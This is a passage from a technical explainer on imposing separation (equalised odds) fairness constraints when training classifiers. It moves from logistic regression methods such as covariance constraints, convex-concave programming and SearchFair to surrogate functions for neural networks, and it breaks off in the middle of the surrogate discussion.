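# Separation fairness constraints: from logistic regression to neural networks

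## What is separation, and what is learning under a constraint?

Binary classification is the task of predicting which of two classes a case belongs to, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a defendant will be arrested again, or whether a patient has a disease. Each case has features x, such as income or age, and a label y, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. A learning algorithm fits a function to past cases with known labels, and the function then predicts the labels of new cases from their features. Some predictions will be wrong, and research on algorithmic fairness concerns how these errors are distributed across groups that differ in a protected attribute s, such as sex or race.

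Separation is one way to define equal error rates across groups. A classifier satisfies it when people with the same true label have the same chance of a positive prediction, whatever their group. Researchers first worked out how to train for separation with logistic regression, which has a linear score. Most of the difficulty in extending these methods to neural networks comes from the networks' nonlinear scores.

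### Scores and predictions

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features,

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d,

and predicts a positive when f(x) is above 0. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) converts the score into a probability, and a score of 0 corresponds to one half. Training means finding the parameters θ with the smallest average loss. The logistic loss of a single case is log(1 + e^(−f(x))) if the case is positive and log(1 + e^(f(x))) if it is negative. A confident score on the right side of 0 costs almost nothing, and a confident score on the wrong side costs roughly its own size.

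A neural network computes its score layer by layer. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, write this as a recursion that starts with a₀ = x. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as max(0, t), to every coordinate. If the last layer has no nonlinearity, the score is f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the output of all the earlier layers. The last step is then logistic regression on φ(x) instead of x, but training has to find φ as well as w and b. The threshold and the loss can stay the same, and so can the fairness definitions below, which involve only the prediction, the label and the group.

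### Three criteria

Two error rates matter for separation, and a third quantity, precision, competes with them:

- true positive rate: TPR = P(f(x) > 0 | y = 1) = true positives / all positives
- false positive rate: FPR = P(f(x) > 0 | y = 0) = false positives / all negatives
- precision = P(y = 1 | f(x) > 0) = true positives / all predicted positives

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical fairness criteria. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), reduces them to essentially three.

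| Criterion | Condition | What must be equal across groups for a yes-or-no prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Independence (demographic parity) | prediction independent of s | share predicted positive |
| Separation (equalised odds) | prediction independent of s, given y | TPR and FPR |
| Sufficiency | y independent of s, given the prediction | precision, and the share of true negatives among predicted negatives |

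Calibration within groups is closely related to sufficiency. It means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who receive a probability of 0.7 are positive.

The name "equalised odds" comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, that equalises only the true positive rate. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) calls the other half, equal false positive rates, predictive equality. Papers differ in which outcome they call positive. A lender can treat either repayment or default as the positive class, and swapping them turns equal opportunity into equal false positive rates but leaves full separation unchanged.

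Separation can hold for the score itself, and therefore at every threshold, or only for the prediction at one threshold. The constraints below concern the prediction at threshold 0, which is the weaker condition.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier produces the results in the first two columns.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives / negatives | 100 / 100 | 50 / 150 | 50 / 150 |
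| True positives | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| False positives | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Share predicted positive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Errors | 40 | 35 | 40 |

The two groups' true positive rates differ by 0.2 and their false positive rates by 0.1, and each gap violates separation. The classifier misses 40% of the positives in group B and 20% in group A.

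In the last column, group B has the same error rates as group A, so separation holds exactly. But precision in group B drops to 40/70, or 0.57, against 0.80 in group A, so a positive prediction is less likely to be correct in group B. Precision was already unequal, and equalising the error rates widened the gap. The total number of errors in group B also rose, from 35 to 40.

### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

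The example is not a freak of the numbers. Write p for a group's base rate, the share of its members who are positive. Then

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)).

If two groups share the same TPR and FPR but differ in p, their precision must differ, unless there are no false positives or no true ones. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the same relation the other way round, during the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in US courts:

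FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · TPR.

With group B's base rate of 0.25, the TPR of 0.80 and a target precision of 0.80, the required FPR is 0.067, or 10 false positives among 150 negatives. Group A has an FPR of 0.20 at the same precision. TPR, FPR and precision therefore can't all be equal across the two groups, and someone has to choose which equality to give up.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for probabilities. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for positives across groups, and equal average scores for negatives across groups. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

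A geometric argument from Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, makes the reason visible. Take the people who receive probability q from a calibrated model. A share 1 − q of them are negative, and each carries an error of q; a share q are positive, and each carries an error of 1 − q. The total error is q(1 − q) on both sides. Summed over a group, this means

(average error on positives) = (1 − p)/p · (average error on negatives).

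In a plot of one error against the other, each group's calibrated models lie on a straight line through the origin. For groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.25, the slopes are 1 and 3. Separation requires both groups to be at the same point, but the lines meet only at the origin, where both errors are zero.

The conflict does not depend on how the model computes its scores, so moving from logistic regression to a neural network cannot remove it. Allowing some tolerance does not remove it either. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only when the data are close to one of the two exceptional cases. Requiring equality in only one error rate, rather than both, helps only a little. Pleiss and colleagues found that this is compatible with calibration, but that no method of achieving the two together does better than replacing the model's predictions for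 randomly chosen people in the better-served group with the group average.

Independence also conflicts with separation. Under separation, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, and the share of a group predicted positive is TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. In the last column of the table, this share is 0.35 for group B and 0.50 for group A. When base rates differ, the shares match only if TPR equals FPR, which makes the classifier useless. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that every pair among the three criteria conflicts. They also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, because groups that differ at all will differ on some measure not on the list. Choosing separation therefore means choosing one kind of equality over others, and that choice needs to be justified.

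### The case for choosing it, and the case against

Hardt and colleagues defended separation mainly by comparing it with independence. If repayment rates differ between groups, independence forbids even a perfect predictor, while separation always allows one. Separation also rules out a model that is accurate only for the majority, and it moves the burden of poor prediction from the group that suffers it to the decision maker, who can respond by collecting better data. Requiring separation usually changes the model, whereas requiring sufficiency often changes little because ordinary training tends to satisfy it anyway. In *Classification*, a standard model trained on US census data is nearly calibrated for the larger racial groups and for both sexes without any intervention.

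Critics reply that a gap in error rates need not reflect unfair treatment. An error rate depends on the whole spread of risk in a group, including people far from the threshold, a problem that *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls infra-marginality. Suppose everyone has a true risk of either 0.6 or 0.2, a model predicts it exactly, and everyone above 0.5 is flagged. If 100 of the 200 people in group A have a risk of 0.6, the false positive rate is 40/120, or 0.33. If only 50 of the 200 people in group B do, it is 20/140, or 0.14. People with the same risk are treated the same in both groups. To close the gap, the decision maker would have to flag some low-risk people in group B or clear some high-risk people in group A.

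*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues that a person who complains of having been "more at risk" of a false positive because of group membership is misreading the false positive rate, which does not measure an individual's risk of error. In the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues show that policies built to satisfy such criteria are typically Pareto dominated, meaning that some other policy does at least as well on every goal and better on some.

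The objection seems right about what a gap proves, but it is a weaker argument against using separation as a constraint. The single-threshold rule that Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer depends on accurate risk estimates and on errors doing about the same harm to everyone. They accept that it can fail where the harm differs or where decisions affect third parties. Calibration is also easy to abuse. In their example, a bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, and its scores can be calibrated yet still shut out creditworthy minority applicants. Separation at least draws attention to who bears the errors. Whether equalising error rates is worth the extra errors depends on how an error affects the person.

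### Separation is only as good as the labels

Every rate in the definition is conditional on y, which in criminal justice usually records a new arrest rather than a new offence. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people with y = 0 may have reoffended. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the measured error rates are misleading. Independence can be measured without y, and Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, gives this as a practical reason why legal and professional frameworks have adopted it.

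The last column of the worked example shows how the damage arises. Suppose one in five of group B's true positives, chosen at random, is recorded as a negative. Of the 40 recorded positives, 32 have a positive prediction, so the recorded TPR is still 0.80. But 38 of the 160 recorded negatives also have a positive prediction, so the recorded FPR is 0.24 and no longer matches group A's 0.20. A classifier that satisfies separation on the true labels therefore appears to violate it, and training against the recorded labels would push the classifier away from true separation.

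*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows that when some positives in one group are recorded as negatives, training with equal opportunity can recover the best classifier under certain conditions, while equalised odds rules that classifier out. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) reached the same conclusion about equalised odds in simulations with label noise of up to 45% in the minority group. This supports using equal opportunity, the weaker criterion, where under-recording is the main worry, but the argument assumes that labels are missing at random within the group.

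Bad labels can also hide the harm they cause. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) covers a different task, marking which pixels belong to an object, but its experiments had clean labels for comparison. On a set of face photographs, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% narrowed the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap widened from 5.5% to 17.0%. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), label bias affected fairness considerably more than a shortage of data from the disadvantaged group did, and that group's true positive rate was especially sensitive to label bias. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) introduces two methods that correct for group-dependent noise, but warns that "correcting" accurate labels may itself increase inequality.

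### Learning under a constraint

Ordinary training minimises the average loss and accepts whatever error rates result. Constrained training restricts the search:

minimise loss(θ) over θ, subject to |Δ_TPR(θ)| ≤ ε and |Δ_FPR(θ)| ≤ ε,

where each Δ is the difference between the two groups in that rate and ε is the tolerance. Parameters that meet every condition are feasible. With ε = 0.05, the original classifier in the example is infeasible on both counts. Each absolute value stands for two inequalities (the gap may not exceed ε in either direction), so separation between two groups amounts to four constraints. Further groups add more. Kliachkin and colleagues use the same general form, though they bound differences in average loss between groups instead of differences in error rates.

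The difficulty of the problem depends largely on convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl. Every local minimum of a convex function (a point that no small step improves on) is also a global minimum (a point that no other point improves on), so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. The logistic loss is convex in θ when the score is linear.

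A neural network's loss is not convex in θ. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes θ but not the function the network computes, so every good solution has others that are equally good. Halfway between two solutions that differ by one such swap, the swapped units are identical, and the network in effect has one fewer hidden unit. The loss there is usually higher than at either solution, which could not happen if the loss were convex.

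The standard tool for constraints is the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the loss with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(θ, λ) = loss(θ) + λ·(Δ(θ) − ε).

As an example with one parameter, suppose we want to minimise (θ − 3)² subject to θ ≤ 1. Without the constraint, the minimum is at θ = 3, which exceeds the limit by 2. The Lagrangian is (θ − 3)² + λ(θ − 1), and for a fixed multiplier λ its minimum is at θ = 3 − λ/2. We start with λ = 0 and, after each minimisation, raise λ by the amount of the violation. The multiplier goes through 0, 2, 3 and 3.5 and approaches 4, while θ goes through 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 and approaches 1, the constrained minimum. The final value of λ is the rate at which the minimum loss would fall if the limit were loosened slightly. A constraint that is met with room to spare ends with a multiplier of 0.

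In convex problems, under mild conditions, the best value reachable through multipliers equals the best constrained loss. In non-convex problems the two can differ, by an amount called the duality gap. Suppose ε = 0.1 and only two models are available, one with a loss of 0.2 and a fairness gap of 0.3, the other with a loss of 0.5 and no fairness gap. Only the second is feasible, so the best constrained loss is 0.5. The Lagrangian's minimum over the two models is the smaller of 0.2 + 0.2λ and 0.5 − 0.1λ, which peaks at 0.4 when λ = 1. The duality gap is therefore 0.1, and minimising the Lagrangian at λ = 1 does not single out the feasible model because the two models tie. A randomised classifier that uses the first model for a random third of predictions and the second for the rest closes the duality gap, since its fairness gap averages 0.1 and its loss averages 0.4.

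Error rates also make training difficult, for logistic regression as much as for neural networks. An error rate is computed by counting the people on one side of a threshold. A tiny change in θ usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the rate stays constant until someone crosses, then jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero or undefined, which gives gradient-based training no direction to follow. The set of feasible θ may also be nonconvex, even when the score is linear and the loss is convex.

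## How is separation imposed on logistic regression?

Error rates have no useful gradients, so researchers working with logistic regression constrained a smoother function of the scores instead, hoping this would also equalize the error rates across groups. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) presents one popular method and calls unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment". The method starts from the constrained problem already described, with a tolerance ε on the gap in the false positive rate, the false negative rate (FNR, equal to 1 − TPR) or both.

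### From counting errors to measuring their depth

A false positive rate counts the negatives on the wrong side of the boundary. Zafar and colleagues instead add up how far they are on the wrong side. For a person with y = 0, let

g(x) = min(0, −f(x)).

This is 0 if the person is correctly given a negative score and −f(x) if the person is a false positive. A false positive with a score of 0.1 contributes −0.1, and one with a score of 2 contributes −2. As a person's score crosses the threshold, g moves away from 0 gradually instead of jumping. For false negatives, g is min(0, f(x)) for people with y = 1. In both cases, g is 0 for everyone with the other label.

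The constraint limits the covariance between group membership and g:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) g(xᵢ) ≤ c.

Here s is 0 in group A and 1 in group B, s̄ is its average over all N people, and the threshold c replaces the tolerance ε. Splitting the sum by group makes it easier to read. Since s̄ = N_B/N, each person in group A has the weight −N_B/N and each person in group B has the weight N_A/N. The covariance is therefore

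(N_A·N_B/N²) · (average g in group B − average g in group A).

Apart from a constant factor, it is the difference between the groups in the average depth of their errors.

Those averages include the positives in each group, so a covariance of 0 does not necessarily mean equal false positive rates. Suppose the base rates are 0.5 in group A and 0.25 in group B, and false positives lie equally far past the decision boundary, on average, in both groups. Negatives make up half of group A and three quarters of group B, so the covariance can be 0 when the false positive rates are 0.30 and 0.20. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) acknowledge the problem in *Fairness Constraints*, the journal version of the work, and average over the negatives only.

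Even the corrected covariance is only a proxy for the error rates. Suppose each group has 100 negatives. Group A has 30 false positives with a score of 0.5 each, and group B has 10 with a score of 1.5 each. The scores add up to 15 in both groups, so the covariance is 0, but the false positive rates are 0.30 and 0.10. The constraint tracks the error rates only if the errors in the two groups have similar average scores.

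The covariance also depends on the scale of the parameters. A linear model's score is the distance to the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector, so halving every parameter, including the intercept, halves the covariance without changing any predicted label. This usually increases the logistic loss, but it remains a way to meet the constraint unless c = 0.

### Convex-concave programming

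The new constraint has useful gradients, but it still isn't convex. For a negative case, g(x) = −max(0, f(x)). With a linear score, max(0, f(x)) is convex in θ, because it is flat and then slopes upwards, so g is concave. Zafar and colleagues call it convex in both versions of the work. The slip does no harm, because the two groups enter the covariance with opposite signs. Writing H_A and H_B for the groups' averages of max(0, f(x)), and absorbing the constant factor into c, the constraints are

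H_A(θ) − H_B(θ) ≤ c and H_B(θ) − H_A(θ) ≤ c.

Each left-hand side is one convex function minus another, whichever sign g has, so it can curve upwards in some places and downwards in others.

*Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (2016) describes a general way of handling problems of this form. Exact methods exist but can be slow, so the usual choice is a heuristic called the convex-concave procedure:

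1. Start from some θ.
2. In each constraint, replace the convex function after the minus sign with its tangent at the current θ.
3. Solve the resulting problem, which is convex, to get a new θ.
4. Repeat until θ stops changing.

A convex function never falls below its tangent, so subtracting the tangent instead of the function makes the left-hand side at least as large as before. Any θ that satisfies the modified constraint therefore also satisfies the original one.

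The procedure can settle on a poor solution if it starts in the wrong place, as an example with one parameter shows. Suppose we want to minimise (θ − 0.5)² subject to 1 − θ² ≤ 0, which allows only θ ≤ −1 or θ ≥ 1. If we start at θ = −2, we replace θ² with its tangent there, −4θ − 4. The constraint becomes θ ≤ −1.25, so the best allowed point is −1.25. The next two rounds give −1.025 and −1.0003, and the procedure settles at −1, where the loss is 2.25. If we start at θ = 2, it settles at 1, where the loss is only 0.25. Both answers are feasible, so we couldn't tell from the first run alone that a much better one exists.

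The basic procedure also needs a feasible starting point. *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* (2017) uses a variant that avoids this requirement by allowing violations at first and raising the penalty on them each round. Neither variant guarantees the best solution, as Zafar and colleagues say of their own method.

### When fixing one error rate helps the other

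Zafar and colleagues first tried the constraint on synthetic data with two features, designed to make ordinary logistic regression err in a chosen way. In the simplest set-up, only the negatives were distributed differently in the two groups. The unconstrained model had an accuracy of 0.85, a false negative rate of 0.14 in both groups, and false positive rates of 0.25 and 0.06. Constraining the false positive rate rotated the decision boundary and cut the gap in false positive rates from 0.19 to 0.02. Accuracy fell to 0.80, and the false negative rates stayed equal.

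Two further set-ups had gaps in both rates. In the table, each gap is the first group's rate minus the second's.

| Set-up | Constraint | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps with opposite signs | none | 0.78 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| | FPR only | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| | FNR only | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| | both | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gaps with the same sign | none | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
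| | FPR only | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| | FNR only | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| | both | 0.69 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

When the differences between two groups in false positive rate and false negative rate have opposite signs, the model predicts positives too readily in one group and too rarely in the other. Moving the boundary to remove false positives from the first group also gives that group more false negatives, so constraining one gap closes both.

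When the signs match, the first group has more errors of both kinds because it is harder to classify. Moving the boundary can then only exchange one kind of error for the other. Closing the false negative gap put more of the first group in the positive class, which more than doubled the false positive gap. Closing both gaps lowered accuracy by 11 points.

The 2019 experiments repeated these set-ups with the corrected covariance, and some of the results were less favorable. In the simplest set-up, a threshold of c = 0 still left false positive rates of 0.15 and 0.10. In the same-sign case with both constraints, the model came close to separation by predicting a positive for nearly everyone. Its false positive rates were 0.80 and 0.85, its false negative rates were 0.02 and 0.01, and its accuracy dropped to 0.58.

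### The COMPAS experiments

The real data came from the dispute over COMPAS, the risk score mentioned earlier, which rates defendants from 1 to 10 using their answers to 137 questions. The news organisation ProPublica collected the records of people screened with COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether each had reoffended within two years. Zafar and colleagues kept the 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, whose recorded reoffending rates were 52% and 39% respectively.

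They trained a new logistic regression rather than using the COMPAS score. It had five features: age bracket, sex, race, number of prior offences, and whether the charge was a felony. Reoffending was the positive class. They trained on half the data, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits.

Without constraints, accuracy was 0.668. Predicting that nobody reoffends would score 0.53, so the features don't carry much information. The false positive rate was 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 0.31 and 0.61. Here and below, each gap is the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants. The two gaps have opposite signs, as in the easier synthetic case.

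| Constraint | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| FPR only | 0.660 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| FNR only | 0.662 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Both | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Both, 2019 version | 0.654 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

The constraints removed most of the disparity and added seven errors per thousand people. But a false negative gap of 0.11 is still large, and using both constraints did no better than constraining the false negative rate alone. Zafar and colleagues blamed the small training set of 2,639 people, which makes the covariance hard to estimate.

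The 2019 result suggests that the original formula was also at fault. The original covariance goes wrong when base rates differ, and here they differ by 13 points. The corrected covariance left gaps of only 0.02 and 0.03. However, the later experiments also differed in using 70% of the data for training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

The 2017 result can be compared with those of two other methods. A crude baseline retrained the model with increasingly large weights on misclassified people from the worse-off group. On COMPAS, it reached an accuracy of 0.660 with gaps of 0.01 and −0.09, but on the same-sign synthetic data its accuracy fell to 0.38. Post-processing with the method of Hardt and colleagues brought both COMPAS gaps to 0.01 in size, at an accuracy of 0.645.

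All of the COMPAS runs used race as an input to the model. The covariance constraint doesn't require this, since it needs the group only during training, and that matters where the law forbids using race in the decision itself. But leaving race out can reduce accuracy, as the 2019 experiments show. Zafar and colleagues trained a model on records of New York police stops in 2012 to predict whether the pedestrian was unarmed. Without constraints, accuracy was 0.751, with gaps of 0.27 in the false positive rate and −0.12 in the false negative rate. With both constraints and race as an input, accuracy was 0.726 and both gaps were 0.07. With both constraints but without race, the gaps were slightly smaller, at 0.05 and 0.04, but accuracy fell to 0.642.

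### Linear relaxations

The covariance constraint is non-convex because g has a kink at the boundary. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018), which targets equal opportunity, removes the kink by replacing the count of missed positives with the linear function (1 − f(x))/2. If the tolerance is zero, the constraint then requires positives in both groups to have the same average score.

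For a linear score this is a simple condition. The average score of a set of people is the score of their average features. If u is the average feature vector of group A's positives minus that of group B's, the constraint is

θ₁u₁ + … + θ_d u_d = 0.

The intercept θ₀ cancels out. The constraint is one linear equation, so the feasible set is flat and the whole problem is convex. Adding a tolerance widens the feasible set into a band, which is also convex.

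Suppose there are two features and u = (2, 1). The constraint is then 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, so θ₂ = −2θ₁ and the score is θ₀ + θ₁(x₁ − 2x₂). We could instead replace the two features with the single feature x₁ − 2x₂ and train without the constraint. Donini and colleagues use the same substitution in general. It leaves one fewer feature, and any linear method can be trained on the new features. Full separation would need a second equation for the negatives. With only two features, two equations would usually force both weights to 0, and the model would give everyone the same score.

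Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, used the same average scores to stand in for both error rates in logistic regression. They added the difference between the groups' average scores to the loss, either squared or as an absolute value, once for the negatives and once for the positives. Both versions are convex. They trained models with a range of weights on these terms, then chose among them by their actual error rates on the training data.

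On COMPAS, the gaps shrank with little loss of accuracy. With the squared terms, Bechavod and Ligett reduced the gaps from 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.02 and 0.03, while accuracy fell from 0.672 to 0.661. They trained on 70% of the data, so their run on half of it is a better comparison with the 2017 covariance results. That run gave an accuracy of 0.659 with gaps of 0.01 and 0.05. Donini and colleagues used support vector machines, which fit a boundary with a different convex loss. On their version of the COMPAS data, the linear model's gap in true positive rates fell from 0.17 to 0.04 while accuracy stayed at 0.76. When Zafar and colleagues ran the same code on their own version in 2019, a gap of 0.09 remained.

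### Why equal average scores are not enough

Suppose each group has four positives, with these scores:

- group A: 1, 1, 1, −3
- group B: −1, −1, −1, 3

In each group, one extreme score offsets the other three, so both averages are 0 and the linear constraint holds exactly. But the true positive rate is 0.75 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

Raising the intercept by 1.5 raises both averages by the same amount, so the constraint still holds. But group A's true positive rate stays at 0.75 while group B's rises from 0.25 to 1, so the gap changes from 0.5 in favour of A to 0.25 in favour of B.

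Donini and colleagues do give a condition under which the relaxation is safe. Replace each positive's score with +1 or −1, according to its sign, and see how much the group's average changes. Half the sum of these changes over the two groups bounds the error:

true gap ≤ half the difference in average scores + half the sum of the changes.

In the example, the averages change from 0 to 0.5 and from 0 to −0.5, so the bound is 0 + 0.5, which equals the true gap. On the paper's datasets, the correction was on the order of 0.01.

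Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, object that this condition is of little practical use. Because it is non-convex, Donini and colleagues check it only after training, when they could compute the true gap instead. The objection seems right, though the small values on real data help to explain why the method often worked.

Lohaus and colleagues also showed that relaxations can fail badly. They worked mainly with demographic parity, but their arguments carry over to equal opportunity if we consider only examples with positive labels. On a small two-feature dataset, they compared the true gap with its relaxations for every slope and intercept of the boundary. Very unfair classifiers counted as fair under the linear relaxation, which they proved never depends on the intercept. The convex-concave relaxation was closer to the true gap but still far off for many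 classifiers.

The problem was worse with flexible models. Lohaus and colleagues trained kernel classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 people from a US census dataset. When they regularised the model only weakly, changing the fairness tolerance had no effect on the true gap. A flexible model can satisfy the linear constraint by pushing a few selected scores to extremes, as in the example above, while leaving nearly all of its predictions unchanged, and neural networks have at least as much freedom to do this.

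### SearchFair

The remedy proposed by Lohaus and colleagues, called SearchFair, keeps a convex relaxation but stops relying on it to measure fairness. It minimises

loss(θ) + λ·R(θ) + β·‖θ‖²,

where R is a convex approximation of the signed gap, without the absolute value, and β is a fixed positive weight on the size of the parameters. Because R has a sign, raising λ pushes the model from favouring one group towards favouring the other. The method then searches for the λ at which the true gap is 0:

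1. Train with λ = 0 and λ = 1, and check that the true gaps have opposite signs.
2. Train with the λ halfway between, and compute the true gap.
3. Keep the half of the interval whose ends have gaps of opposite sign, and repeat.

Ten rounds narrow the interval for λ to about a thousandth of its original width. R can be a poor approximation, as long as it pushes the gap past 0 for some λ in the original interval.

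The search works only if the gap changes continuously with λ. Otherwise the gap could jump from positive to negative without passing through 0. Lohaus and colleagues prove continuity under several conditions. The important one is strong convexity, which means that the objective curves upwards at least as much as some parabola in every direction. It then has exactly one minimum, which moves gradually as λ changes. The term β·‖θ‖² makes the objective strongly convex, provided that the loss and R are already convex. The other conditions are mostly technical, such as requiring that almost nobody has a score of exactly 0.

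In experiments on six datasets, including COMPAS, SearchFair always ended with gaps close to 0. Only a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues matched it. The linear relaxations usually did worse with a nonlinear model than with a linear one.

The guarantee covers only the true gap in the population, which in practice has to be estimated from a sample. It doesn't cover accuracy, and on the census data, reaching demographic parity meant predicting nearly the same label for everyone. It also covers only one gap at a time, but separation has two, and a search over a single λ can't in general bring both to 0.

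### How much convexity there was to lose

Separation is not convex in θ even for logistic regression, so neural networks did not introduce the difficulty. Bechavod and Ligett cite a proof by Woodworth and colleagues that matching both error rates can take exponential time in the worst case, even for linear classifiers with a convex loss. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk, 2024) reports a similar result for demographic parity. Optimising the exact measure over linear models is NP-hard even if the loss is zero everywhere, so the fairness term alone is enough to make the problem hard. The paper still optimises the exact measure, using a yes-or-no variable for which side of the threshold each person falls on, though this takes more computation.

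Some of the difficulty comes from using a single linear score with a fixed cut-off. *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification* (Rezaei, Fathony and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that separation is a linear condition on the predicted probabilities, since an expected error rate is an average of them. It derives a convex training problem whose solution resembles logistic regression with caps or floors on the probabilities in each group. Unlike the covariance constraint, this method requires a person's group at prediction time.

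With a neural network, the loss is no longer convex, and neither is max(0, f(x)) as a function of θ, so the convex-concave procedure loses the structure it depends on. Average scores are no longer linear in θ, and SearchFair's proof fails because the minimum can jump as λ changes. But even for a linear model with a single cut-off and no group input, none of these tools guarantees full separation. The convex methods find the best solution to a relaxed problem, so it is still necessary to compute the actual error rates to check whether the model is fair.

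## What can stand in for error rates when the model is a neural network?

The methods for logistic regression relied on a convex loss and a score linear in the parameters, and a neural network has neither. As in logistic regression, its error rates are step functions without useful gradients, so training needs a surrogate, a smoother function that replaces the count of errors.

### What the network breaks

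The convex-concave procedure works because max(0, f(x)) is convex in θ when the score is linear. This can fail in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its input by θ₁ and then by θ₂, so that a person with x = 1 has the score θ₁θ₂. The score is 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 1 at their midpoint, (1, 1), so it is not convex. The tangent at (1, 1) is θ₁ + θ₂ − 1, which equals 1 at (2, 0), where the score is 0. Subtracting a tangent that lies above the function makes a constraint looser than it should be, so a solution could satisfy the modified constraint and violate the original. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) note in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* that earlier ways around the step function either enforce only an approximation of the constraint or do not apply to neural networks.

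A neural network's score also no longer measures how far a person's features are from the decision boundary. In a linear model, the score is proportional to that distance and the boundary is flat, so people with similar features have similar scores. A network's boundary is curved, and its score measures distance only in the space of φ(x), the output of the earlier layers, which changes during training.

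On the other hand, there is less reason to use a convex surrogate when the loss isn't convex anyway. *FNNC* (Padala and Gujar, 2018) was an early paper to take advantage of this, adding equalised odds and other constraints to a network's loss through Lagrange multipliers. Kliachkin and colleagues avoid the step function by constraining each group's average loss, which is continuous. But equal losses don't imply equal error rates, since a few confident mistakes can add as much loss as many mild ones.

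### Five surrogates

Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, compared the main candidates, both in theory and on real networks. They use "equality of opportunity" for equal false positive rates, so their main formulas condition on y = 0. Let group A be the group with the higher false positive rate before any constraint. Training minimises

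loss(θ) + λ·(average of h(f(x)) over A's negatives − average of h(f(x)) over B's negatives),

where h is the surrogate. If h were the step function, the bracket would be the true gap. The bracket has a sign, so it can go below 0. Bendekgey and Sudderth raise λ step by step and compute the true gap each time, stopping when it is within the tolerance ε.

The surrogates differ in their slopes at very negative and very positive scores. In the table, r is the score.

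| Surrogate | h(r) | Slope at far left | Slope at far right | Bounds the true gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | r | 1 | 1 | no |
| ReLU difference | max(0, r) | 0 | 1 | no |
| Log-sigmoid difference | log(1 + e^r) | 0 | 1 | no |
| Log-sigmoid sum | log(1 + e^r) for A, −log(1 + e^(−r)) for B | 0 for A, 1 for B | 1 for A, 0 for B | yes, after rescaling |
| Sigmoid | σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) | 0 | 0 | yes, after rescaling |

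The first two are familiar from logistic regression. The linear surrogate compares average scores, and the ReLU difference, which uses ReLU(r) = max(0, r), is the corrected covariance constraint up to a constant factor. The log-sigmoid is a version of the ReLU with the kink at 0 smoothed out.

### How a single weight can take over training

The linear surrogate has a serious flaw because the network's scores have no lower bound. The fairness term can therefore also fall without limit, and if λ is large enough, it falls faster than the prediction loss rises.

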